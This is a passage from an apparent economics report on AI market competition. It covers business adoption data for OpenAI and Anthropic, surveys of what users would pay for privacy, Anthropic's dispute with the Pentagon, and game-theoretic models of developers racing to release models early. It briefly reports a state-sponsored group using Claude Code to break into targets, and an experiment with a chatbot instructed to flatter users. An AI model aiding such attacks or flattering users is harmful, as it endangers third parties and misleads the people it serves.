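| Any provider | 46.8% | 50.6% | 56.8% |
| OpenAI | 35.9% | 32.3% | 40.6% |
| Anthropic | 19.5% | 34.4% | 44.8% |

The October figures come from *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, by Ramp's lead economist (Kharazian, 2026). They may not be fully comparable with the earlier figures because Ramp updated its method in June, as its *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* explains.

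Anthropic's early growth did not come mainly from businesses cancelling OpenAI. Ramp found in *Anthropic's breakout month* that 79 per cent of Anthropic's customers in January also paid OpenAI. Each company was losing about 4 per cent of its business customers a month, and Ramp argued that OpenAI would have been losing more if its customers were switching to Anthropic. Anthropic was also becoming the usual choice of first-time buyers, and by February it was winning about 70 per cent of those who chose between the two.

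Ramp's evidence could miss some switching, because a business that moves most of its work to Claude but keeps a few ChatGPT subscriptions still counts as a customer of both. A monthly loss of 4 per cent is also large enough that, if it continued for a year and applied equally to all customers, a company would lose nearly two-fifths of them.

Many businesses still used both OpenAI and Anthropic by the summer. Ramp's *Summer 2026 Business Spending Report* (2026) put the figure at 52 per cent of those that used either. In October, the shares of businesses paying each company added up to 85.4 per cent, but only 56.8 per cent of businesses paid for any AI, so at least 28.6 per cent must have paid both. That is at least 64 per cent of Anthropic's customers and 70 per cent of OpenAI's.

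A business that already pays both companies can move work between them without finding a new supplier or negotiating a new contract. Either company can therefore lose work more easily, even if it rarely loses a customer altogether. Uber, for example, spent its entire 2026 AI budget in four months, largely on Claude Code and another coding tool, and has been testing OpenAI's cheaper alternative, Codex.

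Codex is a close competitor to Claude Code and does better on some tests. Anthropic's business still grew in early 2026, while it limited customers' usage. Kharazian suggested that choosing Claude might have become partly a matter of identity after Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over terms of use.

Ramp's figures cover only its own customers, which it says are larger, faster-growing and more interested in technology than most American firms. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) adds that the figures leave out free tools and AI built into other software. The figures therefore probably understate the reach of Google and Microsoft.

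The adoption figures also count a business that spends $20 the same as one that spends $2 million. Kharazian reports that 1 per cent of the businesses account for 80 per cent of what Ramp's customers pay OpenAI and Anthropic. Most of that 1 per cent are technology, finance and technical services firms backed by venture capital. If a few dozen of them moved their main work to another model, revenue could shift sharply while the adoption figures hardly changed.

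### How long a lead lasts

The most capable model used to stay in the lead for much longer. Demirer and colleagues tracked the highest score on Artificial Analysis's index from late 2022. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 each led for roughly a year. In 2024, Claude 3.5 and then Gemini 1.5 Pro led briefly, before OpenAI's o1 moved well ahead. Since then, the top model has changed more often and led by smaller margins.

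Leads in usage have also been short. Anthropic handled half of OpenRouter's tokens at its peak in early 2025, but by the middle of the year Google was ahead with just over 40 per cent, and xAI surged after August. The ten most popular models in December 2025 handled about 60 per cent of the traffic, and none of them existed in February.

Some of this turnover is between models from the same developer. When Claude 3.7 replaced Claude 3.5 as the leading model, Anthropic kept the customers who switched. Fradkin argues that this kind of loyalty is especially valuable in AI because no company can expect to have the best model all the time. If some customers prefer a company's models anyway, the company keeps some pricing power even while it is behind.

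This pricing power has limits. Neither OpenRouter's data nor Ramp's include the cost of running the models, so high prices don't prove high profits. Kharazian also found that the average price per million tokens fell by 21 per cent in the month to October 2026, although some of that may reflect customers choosing cheaper models. He expects more pressure on prices from SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, whose share of Ramp's customers rose from 4.1 to 6.3 per cent that month.

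Being the first model to do a task well may bring a more lasting benefit. Aubakirova and colleagues found that some models' early users stayed far longer than people who joined later. They think these users had a task that no earlier model could do well, and saw little reason to switch once they found one that could. But the early users may have been unusually committed from the start, in which case being first would explain less of their loyalty.

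A developer that delayed a new model by a few weeks to test it further would therefore probably keep most of its existing customers, especially if they liked its current model. It would be more likely to lose buyers who were starting new projects during those weeks, and some of them might stay with the model they chose instead.

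## Do buyers choose and pay for safer products?

A developer that delays a model for more testing may miss out on some new customers, but a reputation for safety could win it others. Malcolm Murray, who works on AI risk management, argued in 2026 that differentiated products let customers factor risk into what they will pay, as ratings help them do with cars and household appliances. If a family will pay more for a car with a good crash rating, the manufacturer can recover the cost of making the car stronger.

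For this to work with AI, buyers have to be able to see how safe a model is, compare it with its rivals on a common scale, and value the difference enough to pay for it. Whether they value it enough depends on whom the rating protects. A crash rating largely measures how well a car protects the people inside it. An energy rating on a fridge also helps people outside the household, because efficient fridges cause less pollution, but buyers have a selfish reason to read it, since it predicts their electricity bill. Murray's argument should therefore work best for safety that protects the user, and for safety that protects other people but also benefits the buyer.

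### What people say they would pay

Economists measure how much buyers value a feature by their willingness to pay, the most money they would pay for it. Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, estimated this for three ways AI companies treat their users' conversations. In June 2026, Zou, who works at a company called Profound, surveyed 1,999 American adults who had used an AI assistant in the previous month. Zou weighted their answers to match the ages and education of American AI users.

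Each person chose six times between two imaginary subscription plans, with the option of taking neither. The plans varied at random in monthly price, whether humans reviewed conversations, whether the company trained its model on them, and whether answers contained sponsored content. Because price and features varied independently, Zou could estimate how much each affected people's choices.

The statistical model resembles the one that Caoui applied to blind votes. It gives each plan a value,

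*V* = *b*₁ × Review + *b*₂ × Training + *b*₃ × Ads + *b*₄ × Price,

where Review is 1 if humans read conversations and 0 if they don't, and Training and Ads work the same way. The further one plan's value is above the other's, the more likely people are to choose it. The coefficients (the *b*s) have no natural unit, but dividing one of the first three by the price coefficient turns it into dollars.

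If human review lowers a plan's value by 0.448 and each extra dollar a month lowers it by 0.04, a plan with human review would have to be 0.448 / 0.04 = $11.20 a month cheaper to be as attractive as one without. At equal prices, people would choose the plan without review about 61 per cent of the time. These illustrative coefficients reproduce Zou's dollar figure and come close to the reported effect on choices of 11.6 percentage points.

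| What people would pay to avoid, per month | Average | For non-sensitive tasks | For highly sensitive tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human review of conversations | $11.20 | $9.45 | $15.24 |
| Sponsored content in answers | $6.46 | about the same | about the same |
| Training on conversations | $2.97 | $2.42 | $4.35 |

It makes sense that people would pay more for privacy when they had more to hide, but the dollar amounts are harder to believe. They add up to $20.63 a month, about the price of a standard subscription, yet only 32 per cent of the ChatGPT users in the same survey had a paid plan. Only 18 per cent of respondents had ever paid for a plan with better privacy. Zou describes the figures as relative valuations, not market prices, and they exclude cases where people wanted neither of the two plans.

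Many people also lack the information to act on these preferences. More than 80 per cent said they were concerned about how companies use their conversations, but roughly 60 per cent didn't know whether their assistant was trained on those conversations. People who did know used more privacy tools, such as temporary chats, than otherwise similar people who didn't. Knowing was associated with a larger difference in tool use than an extra point of concern on a five-point scale. It may not be the cause, since people who care enough to protect themselves may also be the ones who look up the policy.

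Users' strong dislike of human review conflicts with external safety, because developers can investigate misuse by having staff read suspicious conversations. A company that promises never to do this gives users something they value but makes attackers harder to catch. Anthropic faced the same conflict with business customers when it began keeping their data for 30 days.

Zou also asked people which companies they trusted. Among the 592 who ranked both Claude and ChatGPT, 59 per cent put Claude higher, and Claude ranked above Gemini by 66 to 34. But only 41 per cent of people who knew Claude only by reputation placed it among their three most trusted assistants, compared with 76 per cent of its users. Either using Claude builds trust or people who already trust it are more likely to try it, and we can't tell which from a single survey. Trust had not made Claude popular, since only 7 per cent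 of people used it as their main assistant.

### Paying real money for a label

*The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (Erlei, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) reports an online experiment in which 610 people made choices that affected their pay, rather than hypothetical ones. They chose between a standard basket of products worth 20 coins and an AI-personalised basket worth 35, with 50 coins equal to a dollar. To get the personalised basket, they had to share some personal data, which might then leak to a seller's pricing algorithm. If it leaked, the algorithm would charge them 30 coins more for another product. A comparison group also shared data but faced the extra charge through a lottery instead of a leak.

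When participants knew that the chance of a leak was 30 per cent, about half used the AI, the same as in the comparison group. When they knew only that the chance was between 10 and 50 per cent, fewer used it than in the comparison group. The shares were 56 per cent in the comparison group, 42 per cent among people who shared data about their preferences, and 34 per cent among those who shared their age, gender and income. This supports part of Murray's argument, because it suggests that a company could win customers by giving a credible figure for a risk that its rivals describe only vaguely.

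Participants then bid for a label that would guarantee no leak in a second round. The computer drew a random price between 0 and 30 coins, and anyone who had bid at least that much bought the label at that price. A bid affected whether people got the label but not what they paid for it, so they had no reason to bid less than they thought the label was worth.

Financially, the label was worth at most 15 coins, because people could always take the standard basket and lose only the 15 extra coins. Those who had used the AI bid an average of 17.7 coins (about 35 cents) for the label, and those who hadn't bid 13.6. Erlei and colleagues take this as a sign that credible privacy labels could pay for themselves.

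That conclusion may be too optimistic. Bids were similar in the comparison group, where people paid to avoid a lottery rather than a leak, so bidders probably valued mainly the protection from losing money. The best bid of 15 was also the midpoint of the permitted range, and careless bids would average out to roughly the same figure. The label was perfectly accurate by design, but Erlei and colleagues cite research that found discrepancies between Apple's privacy labels and apps' actual policies. They also cite earlier field experiments in which many shoppers refused to pay even a modest premium for privacy.

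A third study, *Demand for Conversational AI* (Ash, Capozza and Galletta, 2026), reports a conjoint experiment, which varies several features of a product at once to measure how each affects demand. The 1,989 American participants considered assistants for administration, studying, wellness, friendship and romance. Privacy and personalisation both affected demand. Making the assistant free raised interest sharply, though less for friendship and romance, where people also seemed to worry about stigma. A company that charges for extra privacy therefore has to overcome the appeal of a free rival.

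### Warnings that change opinions but not decisions

Murray's argument applies fairly easily to privacy, because most people want it once they understand what they are getting, but less easily to flattery, which many people enjoy. A label could still help if it made users discount the chatbot's praise or choose a more honest chatbot.

*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 2,610 people. Each discussed a real conflict from their own life, such as a time they had excluded someone, with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat the user's behaviour as reasonable. One group saw no label, and the others saw a banner throughout the conversation. The mildest banner said only that the chatbot was AI, a stronger one added that it might agree with users even when they were wrong, and the strongest also warned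 of harm to relationships and well-being.

The mildest banner had no detectable effect. The two stronger banners made people trust the chatbot less, think it less objective and feel less inclined to use it again, but the changes were small. For example, people's inclination to use it again fell by 0.15 and 0.11 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much people's answers vary).

Seeing a warning banner did not reliably change how convinced people were that they had been right in their conflict, or how willing they were to apologise or make amends. The experiment can't rule out a small benefit. For the banner that warned only about agreement, the results are compatible with anything from a slight increase in people's sense of being right to a reduction of 0.19 standard deviations, which is larger than the smallest effect the researchers had decided in advance would matter.

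These results are discouraging for labels meant to protect people who keep using the product. They are slightly more encouraging for the theory that labels reward safer companies, because people were less keen to return to a chatbot with a warning on it. But participants couldn't choose a less flattering competitor, so the experiment doesn't show how many would have switched. The other person in the quarrel, who didn't see the warning banner, also loses if an apology never comes.

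### Why businesses change supplier

Businesses have more reason than consumers to investigate a supplier, and many employ people to do it. Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm, reported in 2024 (quoted in Willison, 2024) that organisations moving to a new language model most often cited security and safety as a reason (46 per cent), followed by price (44 per cent), performance (42 per cent) and expanded capabilities (41 per cent).

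Menlo had invested in Anthropic, which stood to gain if buyers believed that businesses choose on safety. Even taken at face value, the figures are weak evidence about demand for external safety, because a bank that mentions "security and safety" may be thinking of its own data. The percentages add up to well over 100, so organisations could give several reasons, and a reason that many gave did not necessarily decide their choice. Menlo itself linked Anthropic's growth that year to capability, saying that some businesses had moved from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet when the newer model became the best available.

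Newer and more independent evidence shows more about what businesses do than why. Ramp's payment records, for example, show which suppliers its customers pay but not their reasons. The dispute over data retention is more informative. The customers who objected to Anthropic's rule cared a great deal about safety, but their concern was for their own safety and their clients'.

### A test of external safety

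There is no direct evidence on what buyers would pay for external safety. The experiments above concerned people's own data, money and judgement. None offered participants a choice between, say, a cheaper assistant and one better at refusing to help with a cyberattack.

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is the nearest thing to a real test. In February 2026 the Pentagon demanded unrestricted use of Anthropic's technology. Anthropic wanted to exclude mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision. According to Tom's Hardware, the Pentagon gave the company until 27 February to comply or lose a $200 million contract. The day before the deadline, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company could not "in good conscience accede" (Fortune, 2026). He added that the Pentagon's latest wording had made almost no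 progress on either issue.

That Friday, the Trump administration ordered government agencies to stop using Claude and designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. OpenAI accepted a Pentagon contract, but its CEO, Sam Altman, called Anthropic's exclusion a "very bad decision" and urged the government to reverse it.

Many app users took Anthropic's side. eWeek's *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge 295% After OpenAI Accepts Pentagon Contract* also reports, using figures from the market research firm Sensor Tower, that American downloads of ChatGPT fell by 13 per cent on the Saturday and another 5 per cent on the Sunday. One-star reviews rose by 775 per cent on the Saturday. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), also citing Sensor Tower, reported that Claude had overtaken ChatGPT in American phone downloads for the first time. In early March, Fortune (2026) reported Anthropic's claim that more than a million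 people a day were signing up for Claude.

Percentages like these can make a small change look large. A 295 per cent rise means almost four times the usual number, so if one user in a thousand normally deletes the app on a given day, about four in a thousand did so that weekend. Downloads and sign-ups also don't show how many people paid for a subscription, or how many were still using Claude a month later.

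ChatGPT still had a clear lead by June. In Zou's survey, it was the main assistant of 58 per cent of users, compared with 7 per cent for Claude, although 34 per cent had used Claude in the past month. Zou surveyed people only once, so Claude's share may have been lower before the dispute. But it would almost certainly have been larger by June if the weekend's protest had led a large part of ChatGPT's audience to change their main assistant for good.

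### What else was helping Anthropic

Anthropic kept growing among businesses, and by April it had overtaken OpenAI among Ramp's customers. Ramp's economist thought the dispute might have played a part.

Claude Code is at least as plausible an explanation, since it was already selling well before the dispute. Programming also seems to have mattered among consumers, since Claude handled 33 per cent of coding tasks in Zou's survey, nearly five times its overall share. A programmer who switched in March might have admired Anthropic's refusal, wanted the better coding tool, or both.

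The dispute also came just weeks after Anthropic's Super Bowl campaign against advertising in chatbots. The dispute put the company's name in the news for several days, which might have attracted curious people who had no view on autonomous weapons. A before-and-after comparison of people who don't write code would better distinguish these explanations, but neither Zou's survey nor Ramp's records provide one.

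It is also unclear how much the users who did switch out of principle cared about external safety. Autonomous weapons endanger other people, but Americans who object to mass surveillance of Americans may be worried about being watched themselves. Others may have wanted to punish OpenAI or the Trump administration. Their reaction shows that some people will choose an AI product on ethical grounds when a conflict is simple and widely reported, but not how much a developer would earn from a better defence against biological misuse.

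That same week, Anthropic weakened one of its safety policies. City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI* reports that the company would no longer stop developing a potentially dangerous model if a competitor had already released a similar one. The change had no obvious effect on the surge in sign-ups, and most of the new users had probably never heard of it. A rule about developing future models is much harder for customers to notice, let alone compare with a rival's, than a public refusal to help build weapons.

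### What the refusal cost

Even if the Pentagon had paid the full $200 million within six months, the contract would have been only about 1.2 per cent of Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026. The designation put more than the contract at risk, because it also affected companies that work for the Pentagon. Fortune reported in March that Anthropic was losing big partnerships with defence contractors.

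Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts, with opposite results. In August, a federal judge in California called it "unlawful retaliation" and found no meaningful threat to national security, according to *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026). But the Pentagon had also relied on a separate rule, and in September an appeals court in Washington upheld its use of that rule by two votes to one. The Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department, according to *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (ETV Bharat, 2026). The ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government.

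The majority saw no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but held that its motives didn't matter. The judges thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a company able to build restrictions into Claude would use them to block work that the department considered necessary and permitted by contract. The restrictions differentiated Anthropic horizontally, on ethics instead of tone, since they won it admirers among app users but made it a less reliable supplier to the Pentagon.

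A government can also do more damage to a developer than an ordinary customer can by leaving. Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that Anthropic told investors it might suffer "material revenue losses" because of the February events. The prospectus also describes separate restrictions in June, when the Commerce Department limited exports of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and Anthropic disabled both models for all customers to comply. The department later lifted the restrictions, but Anthropic warned that similar measures could follow and damage its reputation with customers.

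### Reputation after an accident

External safety might still be profitable if it prevents scandals. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports Anthropic's warning that failing to manage AI safety risks could hurt its brand and financial results. Customers who would never pay extra for protection against cyberattacks might still leave a company after reading that its model had caused a notorious one, even if they didn't understand the company's safeguards.

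So far, misuse does not seem to have driven many customers away. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude Code to try to break into roughly 30 targets, and the group succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic's share of Ramp's customers more than doubled between January and October 2026. Buyers may have been reassured that Anthropic caught the attackers and disclosed it, or they may simply have wanted the coding tool. Buyers might react differently to a far more destructive attack, but a developer would have to pay for safeguards before knowing whether they would.

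## Why might competition lead firms to release too early?

A developer can lose customers by doing extra testing, and the tests may find nothing wrong. In several economic models of this problem, competition can push companies into releasing products that all of them would rather have tested first. The models differ on whether adding more competitors makes this worse.

### A race with one winner

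*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team chooses how careful to be, and being careful slows it down. The chance of a disaster depends only on how careful the winner was. A team that cuts corners is more likely to win, which gives the others a reason to cut corners too.

How much risk a team takes depends partly on how much it minds losing. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which builds on the same model, assigns a value of 1 to a safe victory, 0 to a disaster and 1 − *e* to a rival's safe victory, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, a team values a rival's safe victory as much as its own, so it has no reason to take risks. If *e* is 1, it considers losing to a rival as bad as a disaster.

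In *Racing to the precipice*, having more teams can increase the danger, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. Knowing how the other teams are doing can also increase it.

No single developer has won the AI market so far. A developer with a finished model usually chooses between selling it now and testing it for longer.

### Testing or releasing

Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) model the release decision in *AI Safety and Competition*, starting with a single company and two periods. The company has a product that may be safe or unsafe. A safe product earns a profit of 1 in each period it is on sale and gives consumers a further benefit, *C*. An unsafe one causes harm *D*, of which the company pays only a part, its liability *L*.

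If the company releases the product in the first period, it finds out for certain whether the product is safe, and withdraws it if it isn't. It can instead spend the first period testing the product and release it in the second. The tests never flag a safe product as unsafe, but they miss some unsafe ones.

A company that releases early collects a period's profit if all goes well, and its customers test the product more thoroughly than its own staff could. If the company values both periods equally, it won't test before release unless its tests catch more than half of unsafe products.

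This reasoning assumes that the company can withdraw the product before it does further harm. A developer can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, but it can't recall open weights. If the company can't withdraw the product, it saves nothing by learning that the product is unsafe.

### How much a company should pay for harm

It might seem that a company should pay for all the harm it causes. But Choi and colleagues show that this would make a monopolist too cautious, because it would bear all the harm and collect only part of the benefit. Its interests match society's when

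*L* = *D* / (1 + *C*).

Suppose consumers gain three dollars for every dollar of profit, so *C* is 3, and an unsafe product does 20 units of harm. The right liability is 20 / 4 = 5. If the product has a 20 per cent chance of being unsafe, selling it untested for one period is worth 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 5 = −0.2 to the company and 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 20 = −0.8 to society. Society's gains and losses are both four times the company's, so the sale is worthwhile for the company only when it is worthwhile for society. If the liability were only 2, the sale would be worth 0.4 to the company but still −0.8 to society.

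A company can't pay for a catastrophe that costs more than everything it owns, and it can't pay anyone after an existential one. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that liability could still discourage dangerous releases, because a developer can't tell in advance whether a badly aligned system would cause a survivable disaster, for which it would have to pay, or something worse. If the fear of paying leads the developer to hold the system back, it prevents both outcomes.

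### Adding a rival

When two companies compete, setting the right liability may not be enough to keep them from releasing too early. In the model of Choi and colleagues, the two companies split the market equally if they enter at the same time. If only one enters early and its product is safe, it keeps a larger share after the other enters. This first-mover advantage could come from data about users, using the better model to build the next one, or customers' reluctance to switch.

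The companies' risks may also be correlated, meaning that if one product is unsafe, the other is more likely to be unsafe too. Developers train their models in similar ways, so they may make the same mistakes.

In the simplest version, tests catch every unsafe product. Early release then reveals nothing that testing wouldn't, and if it also loses money on average, the two companies would earn most in total by waiting. But each also cares about its share. If its rival waits, a company that releases early gains

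P(both safe) × (*a* − 1/2) × *V* − *c*,

where *a* is the share that a sole early entrant keeps, *V* is the value of the later market, and *c* is the expected cost of releasing early. The first term includes the chance that both products are safe because a head start helps only against a rival that has something to sell. If the rival's product fails its tests, the company gets the whole later market anyway.

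In this hypothetical example, each product is safe 80 per cent of the time, *V* is 1, *a* is 0.8, and *c* is 0.2, as in the liability example. If the risks are independent, both products are safe 64 per cent of the time. The head start is then worth 0.64 × 0.3 = 0.192, slightly less than its cost of 0.2, so the company waits if it expects its rival to wait. If the risks are perfectly correlated, both products are safe 80 per cent of the time. The head start is then worth 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24, so the company releases early.

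With perfect correlation, each company earns 0.40 if both wait. If only one releases early, it earns 0.44 and its rival earns 0.16. If both release early, each earns 0.30. Releasing early is the better choice whatever the other company does, so both do so and each earns 0.10 less than if both had waited.

A company's decision can also depend on what it expects its rival to do. If the rival releases early, a company that does the same serves only half the early market and, in this model, bears only half the expected loss (0.1 instead of 0.2). If the head start is worth more than 0.2, a company therefore releases early whatever its rival does. If it is worth less than 0.1, the company waits whatever its rival does. Between those values, it does what it expects its rival to do. Choi and colleagues describe a race that starts this way as driven by "fear of missing out".

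| Share kept by a sole early entrant | Risks | Value of the head start | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | Perfectly correlated | 0.240 | Both release early |
| 80% | Independent | 0.192 | Both wait or both release early |
| 65% | Perfectly correlated | 0.120 | Both wait or both release early |
| 65% | Independent | 0.096 | Both wait |

If each company lost the full 0.2 by releasing early, however many customers it had, both would wait in every case but the first. The better assumption depends on the type of harm. Damage from bad advice grows with the number of people who receive it. But an attacker needs only one account, so sharing the market with a rival doesn't halve the chance that someone will use a company's model in an attack.

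Liability in this example is already at the level that would align a monopolist's interests with society's. It would have to rise from 5 to more than 6.4 to rule out a race in the first row, but companies would then sometimes hold back products that society would benefit from having sooner.

### Waiting for someone else to go first

Competition can also make companies too slow to release. If their products' risks are highly correlated and their tests are unreliable, each company can learn a lot by watching what happens to the other's product, so each would prefer its rival to release first.

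Suppose the risks are still perfectly correlated, but tests catch only 88 per cent of unsafe products and an early entrant keeps only 60 per cent of the later market. If both companies wait, each earns 0.287, for a total of about 0.57. If one releases early, the total rises to 0.60, but that company gets only 0.28 while the other gets 0.32, so neither wants to go first.

Waiting is a mistake here only because the harm is moderate and the companies can withdraw their products. Choi and colleagues show that if the potential harm to society is large enough, and the two periods matter about equally, society does best when neither company releases early. Waiting may then protect people who never agreed to be part of the experiment, even if the companies see it as a wasted opportunity.

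They also study partly correlated risks when a company's liability equals one period's profit and each product is more likely than not to be unsafe. As the danger rises, the main problem changes from companies racing to companies waiting for each other. Once the chance that a product is unsafe passes about 73 per cent, neither company releases early, and releasing early wouldn't raise their combined profit. At 60 per cent, a race would start only if an early entrant could keep more than three-quarters of the market or if fear of missing out led the companies to race.

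### Whether differentiation slows the race

Choi and colleagues leave product differentiation out of their main model, but it might matter through its effect on *a*. If lawyers prefer one company's AI and programmers prefer another's, the company that releases first takes few customers from its rival, so *a* is lower. In the example with independent risks, reducing *a* from 0.8 to 0.65 is enough to make both companies wait.

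Loyalty that customers develop by using a product has the opposite effect. A business that connects its software to the first good model available may never get round to switching models, which raises *a*. OpenRouter's data contain signs of both effects, since the most popular models changed often but some kept their early users.

Developers could also reduce the correlation between their risks by building technically different systems. In the example, moving from perfectly correlated to independent risks lowers the value of a head start from 0.24 to 0.192. But if both companies still released early, independent risks would raise the chance that at least one product was unsafe from 20 to 36 per cent. This increase matters most for attacks, because an attacker can choose whichever model will help.

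Giving models different personalities wouldn't reduce the correlation if the companies still trained and tested them in the same way. Two models with similar personalities could also have quite different weaknesses.

Differentiation may make racing more attractive by increasing profits. Companies that sell distinct products can charge more when both are on the market, which raises *V*. If *V* rose from 1 to 1.25 in the example with independent risks, the head start would be worth 0.24 again, cancelling the benefit of independent risks.

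Choi and colleagues examine the reverse case in an appendix, where competition lowers the profit per customer, as it would if the products were very similar. Each company then has less to gain from releasing early, but so do the two companies as a group, and the group's gain sometimes falls by more. The range of cases in which they release early against their joint interest therefore grows in some parts of the model and shrinks in others. If the harm is so great that society prefers waiting in any case, the effect is no longer mixed, and lower profits make early release less likely.

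### Racing for a prize nobody should want

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model a race with a single large prize, in which firms try to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as people. Each firm divides its resources between speed, which improves its chance of finishing first, and safety, which makes a catastrophe less likely.

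In this model, splitting a fixed amount of resources among more firms shifts those resources towards speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but it makes AGI safer only when there are few firms, and more dangerous once the number of firms passes a critical level.

Above the same critical size, firms keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. In an article by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had joined the race, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

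Suppose a firm gains 1 from winning the race to build AGI and loses 10 in a catastrophe, whoever causes it. If AGI has a 20 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the expected value of winning is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 10 = −1.2, so the firm would stop everyone from building AGI if it could. But if a rival is going ahead anyway, the firm can expect −2 if it stays out and −1.6 if it joins with an even chance of winning. Joining is therefore less bad, as long as it adds little to the danger. If joining raised the chance of a catastrophe to 25 per cent, the firm would expect about −2.1 and would do better to stay out.

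In the model of Choi and colleagues, greater danger discourages early release, because a company that holds back loses nothing if its rival's product turns out to be unsafe. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* reaches a conclusion closer to that of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues. It describes a "suicide region" in which firms rush to deploy AI even though they expect to lose by it, because waiting is worth so little when the winner takes everything. The region expands as the potential catastrophe gets worse, perhaps partly because a worse catastrophe makes more releases lossmaking.

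These races could explain why the heads of AI companies warn about the technology while spending billions on it. Bueno de Mesquita suggests that a firm may support regulation because regulation would relieve the pressure to match its rivals. A firm may also benefit from promising to go more slowly if its rivals believe the promise, since they should then slow down too.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that continually choose how fast to develop AI while knowledge about safety advances at a steady rate. Once either firm's capability gets ahead of that knowledge, both face a risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. When the firms are equally capable, they both pause if capability is only slightly ahead of safety knowledge, but race if it is far ahead. Pausing is probably worthwhile when the gap is small because safety will soon catch up. If the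 risk grows in proportion to the gap, racing remains possible even when safety knowledge advances almost as fast as firms can develop AI.

### Why more competitors might help

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) models players who each decide how tightly to restrict their own version of a technology. Looser restrictions make the technology more powerful, but past some unknown point they cause a catastrophe that hurts everyone. The player with the loosest restrictions determines the level of danger for all. In earlier work, Polborn had found that additional competitors can make a race safer.

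If there is no catastrophe, player *i* wins with probability

*x*ᵢ^α / (*x*₁^α + … + *x*ₙ^α),

where *x* measures how loose each player's restrictions are and α (alpha) how much a small advantage matters. Suppose two players start with identical restrictions and one loosens its own by 1 per cent. If α is 3, its chance of winning rises from 50 to 50.7 per cent. If α is 30, it rises to about 57 per cent.

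All firms end up with equally loose restrictions, because any firm stricter than the loosest one could relax a little and become stronger without adding to the danger. How loose the restrictions get depends on the firm that values winning most, even if all the others are more cautious.

Polborn works out the chance of a catastrophe for a case in which the danger rises in proportion to *x*. If the keenest player values winning at π times what it would lose in a catastrophe, and there are *N* players, the chance is

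1 / (1 + *N*²(1 + π/*N*) / ((*N* − 1)απ)).

With π set at 0.1, so that a catastrophe is ten times as bad as winning is good, the formula gives these results:

| Number of competitors | Chance of catastrophe, α = 3 | Chance of catastrophe, α = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.7% | 41.7% |
| 5 | 4.5% | 32.0% |
| 10 | 2.6% | 21.1% |

These are the safest outcomes the players could settle on. They could also settle on having no restrictions, since a player that restricted itself alone would lose power without making anyone safer.

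The risk falls as competitors are added because a small advantage improves a player's chance of winning by less in a larger field. With α at 30, loosening restrictions by 1 per cent adds about 7 percentage points to that chance against one rival, but only 3 against nine. The extra danger is the same in both cases, and so is the harm a catastrophe would do to the player. This result depends on players valuing victory no more than they fear the catastrophe. Otherwise, they may have so much less to lose as the field grows that they become more reckless.

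Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues get the opposite result because their firms compete to be first and must divide the same resources between safety and speed. Polborn's players can tighten their restrictions without giving up any resources, and they all have a product to compete with. He thinks his main results would mostly hold if the dangerous activity itself cost money, so a cost alone probably doesn't explain the difference. The models also differ in whose carelessness causes the catastrophe. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a team's caution matters only if that team wins, which is less likely when there are more teams. In Polborn's, any player that becomes looser than the others endangers everyone, whether or not it wins.

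Polborn's assumption fits the misuse of AI models already on sale, since attackers can look for the one with the weakest safeguards. The 2026 model fits a race to build AGI between developers with limited researchers and chips. Frontier developers may be in both situations at once, in which case an additional competitor could make one kind of harm less likely and the other more likely.

Differentiation could also lower Polborn's α. He notes that the formula for winning can instead describe how the players share a market, and α then measures how strongly customers reward a less restricted product. If customers chose mainly on tone, price or compatibility with their software, α would be low. With two competitors, lowering it from 30 to 3 cuts the chance of a catastrophe from 42 to 7 per cent, a much larger reduction than going from two competitors to ten. But differentiation wouldn't lower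 α if companies set themselves apart by refusing less.

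## Does making products less alike change how much firms invest in safety?

When a company makes its product safer, its return is the number of customers it gains multiplied by the profit on each. Differentiation reduces the number of customers gained, because fewer people switch companies over a small improvement in safety. But it also raises the profit on each customer, because companies selling distinct products can charge more. Which effect is stronger depends largely on how the companies earn their money.

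### Two companies and a line of buyers

A standard economic model, named after the economist Harold Hotelling, makes this easier to see. The version below is an illustration with invented numbers.

Imagine buyers spread evenly along a line of length 1. The company at one end sells a warm, talkative assistant, and the company at the other end sells a curt one. A buyer's position on the line shows which manner they prefer. Buying from a company at distance *d* is worth

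*v* + *θs* − *p* − *td*

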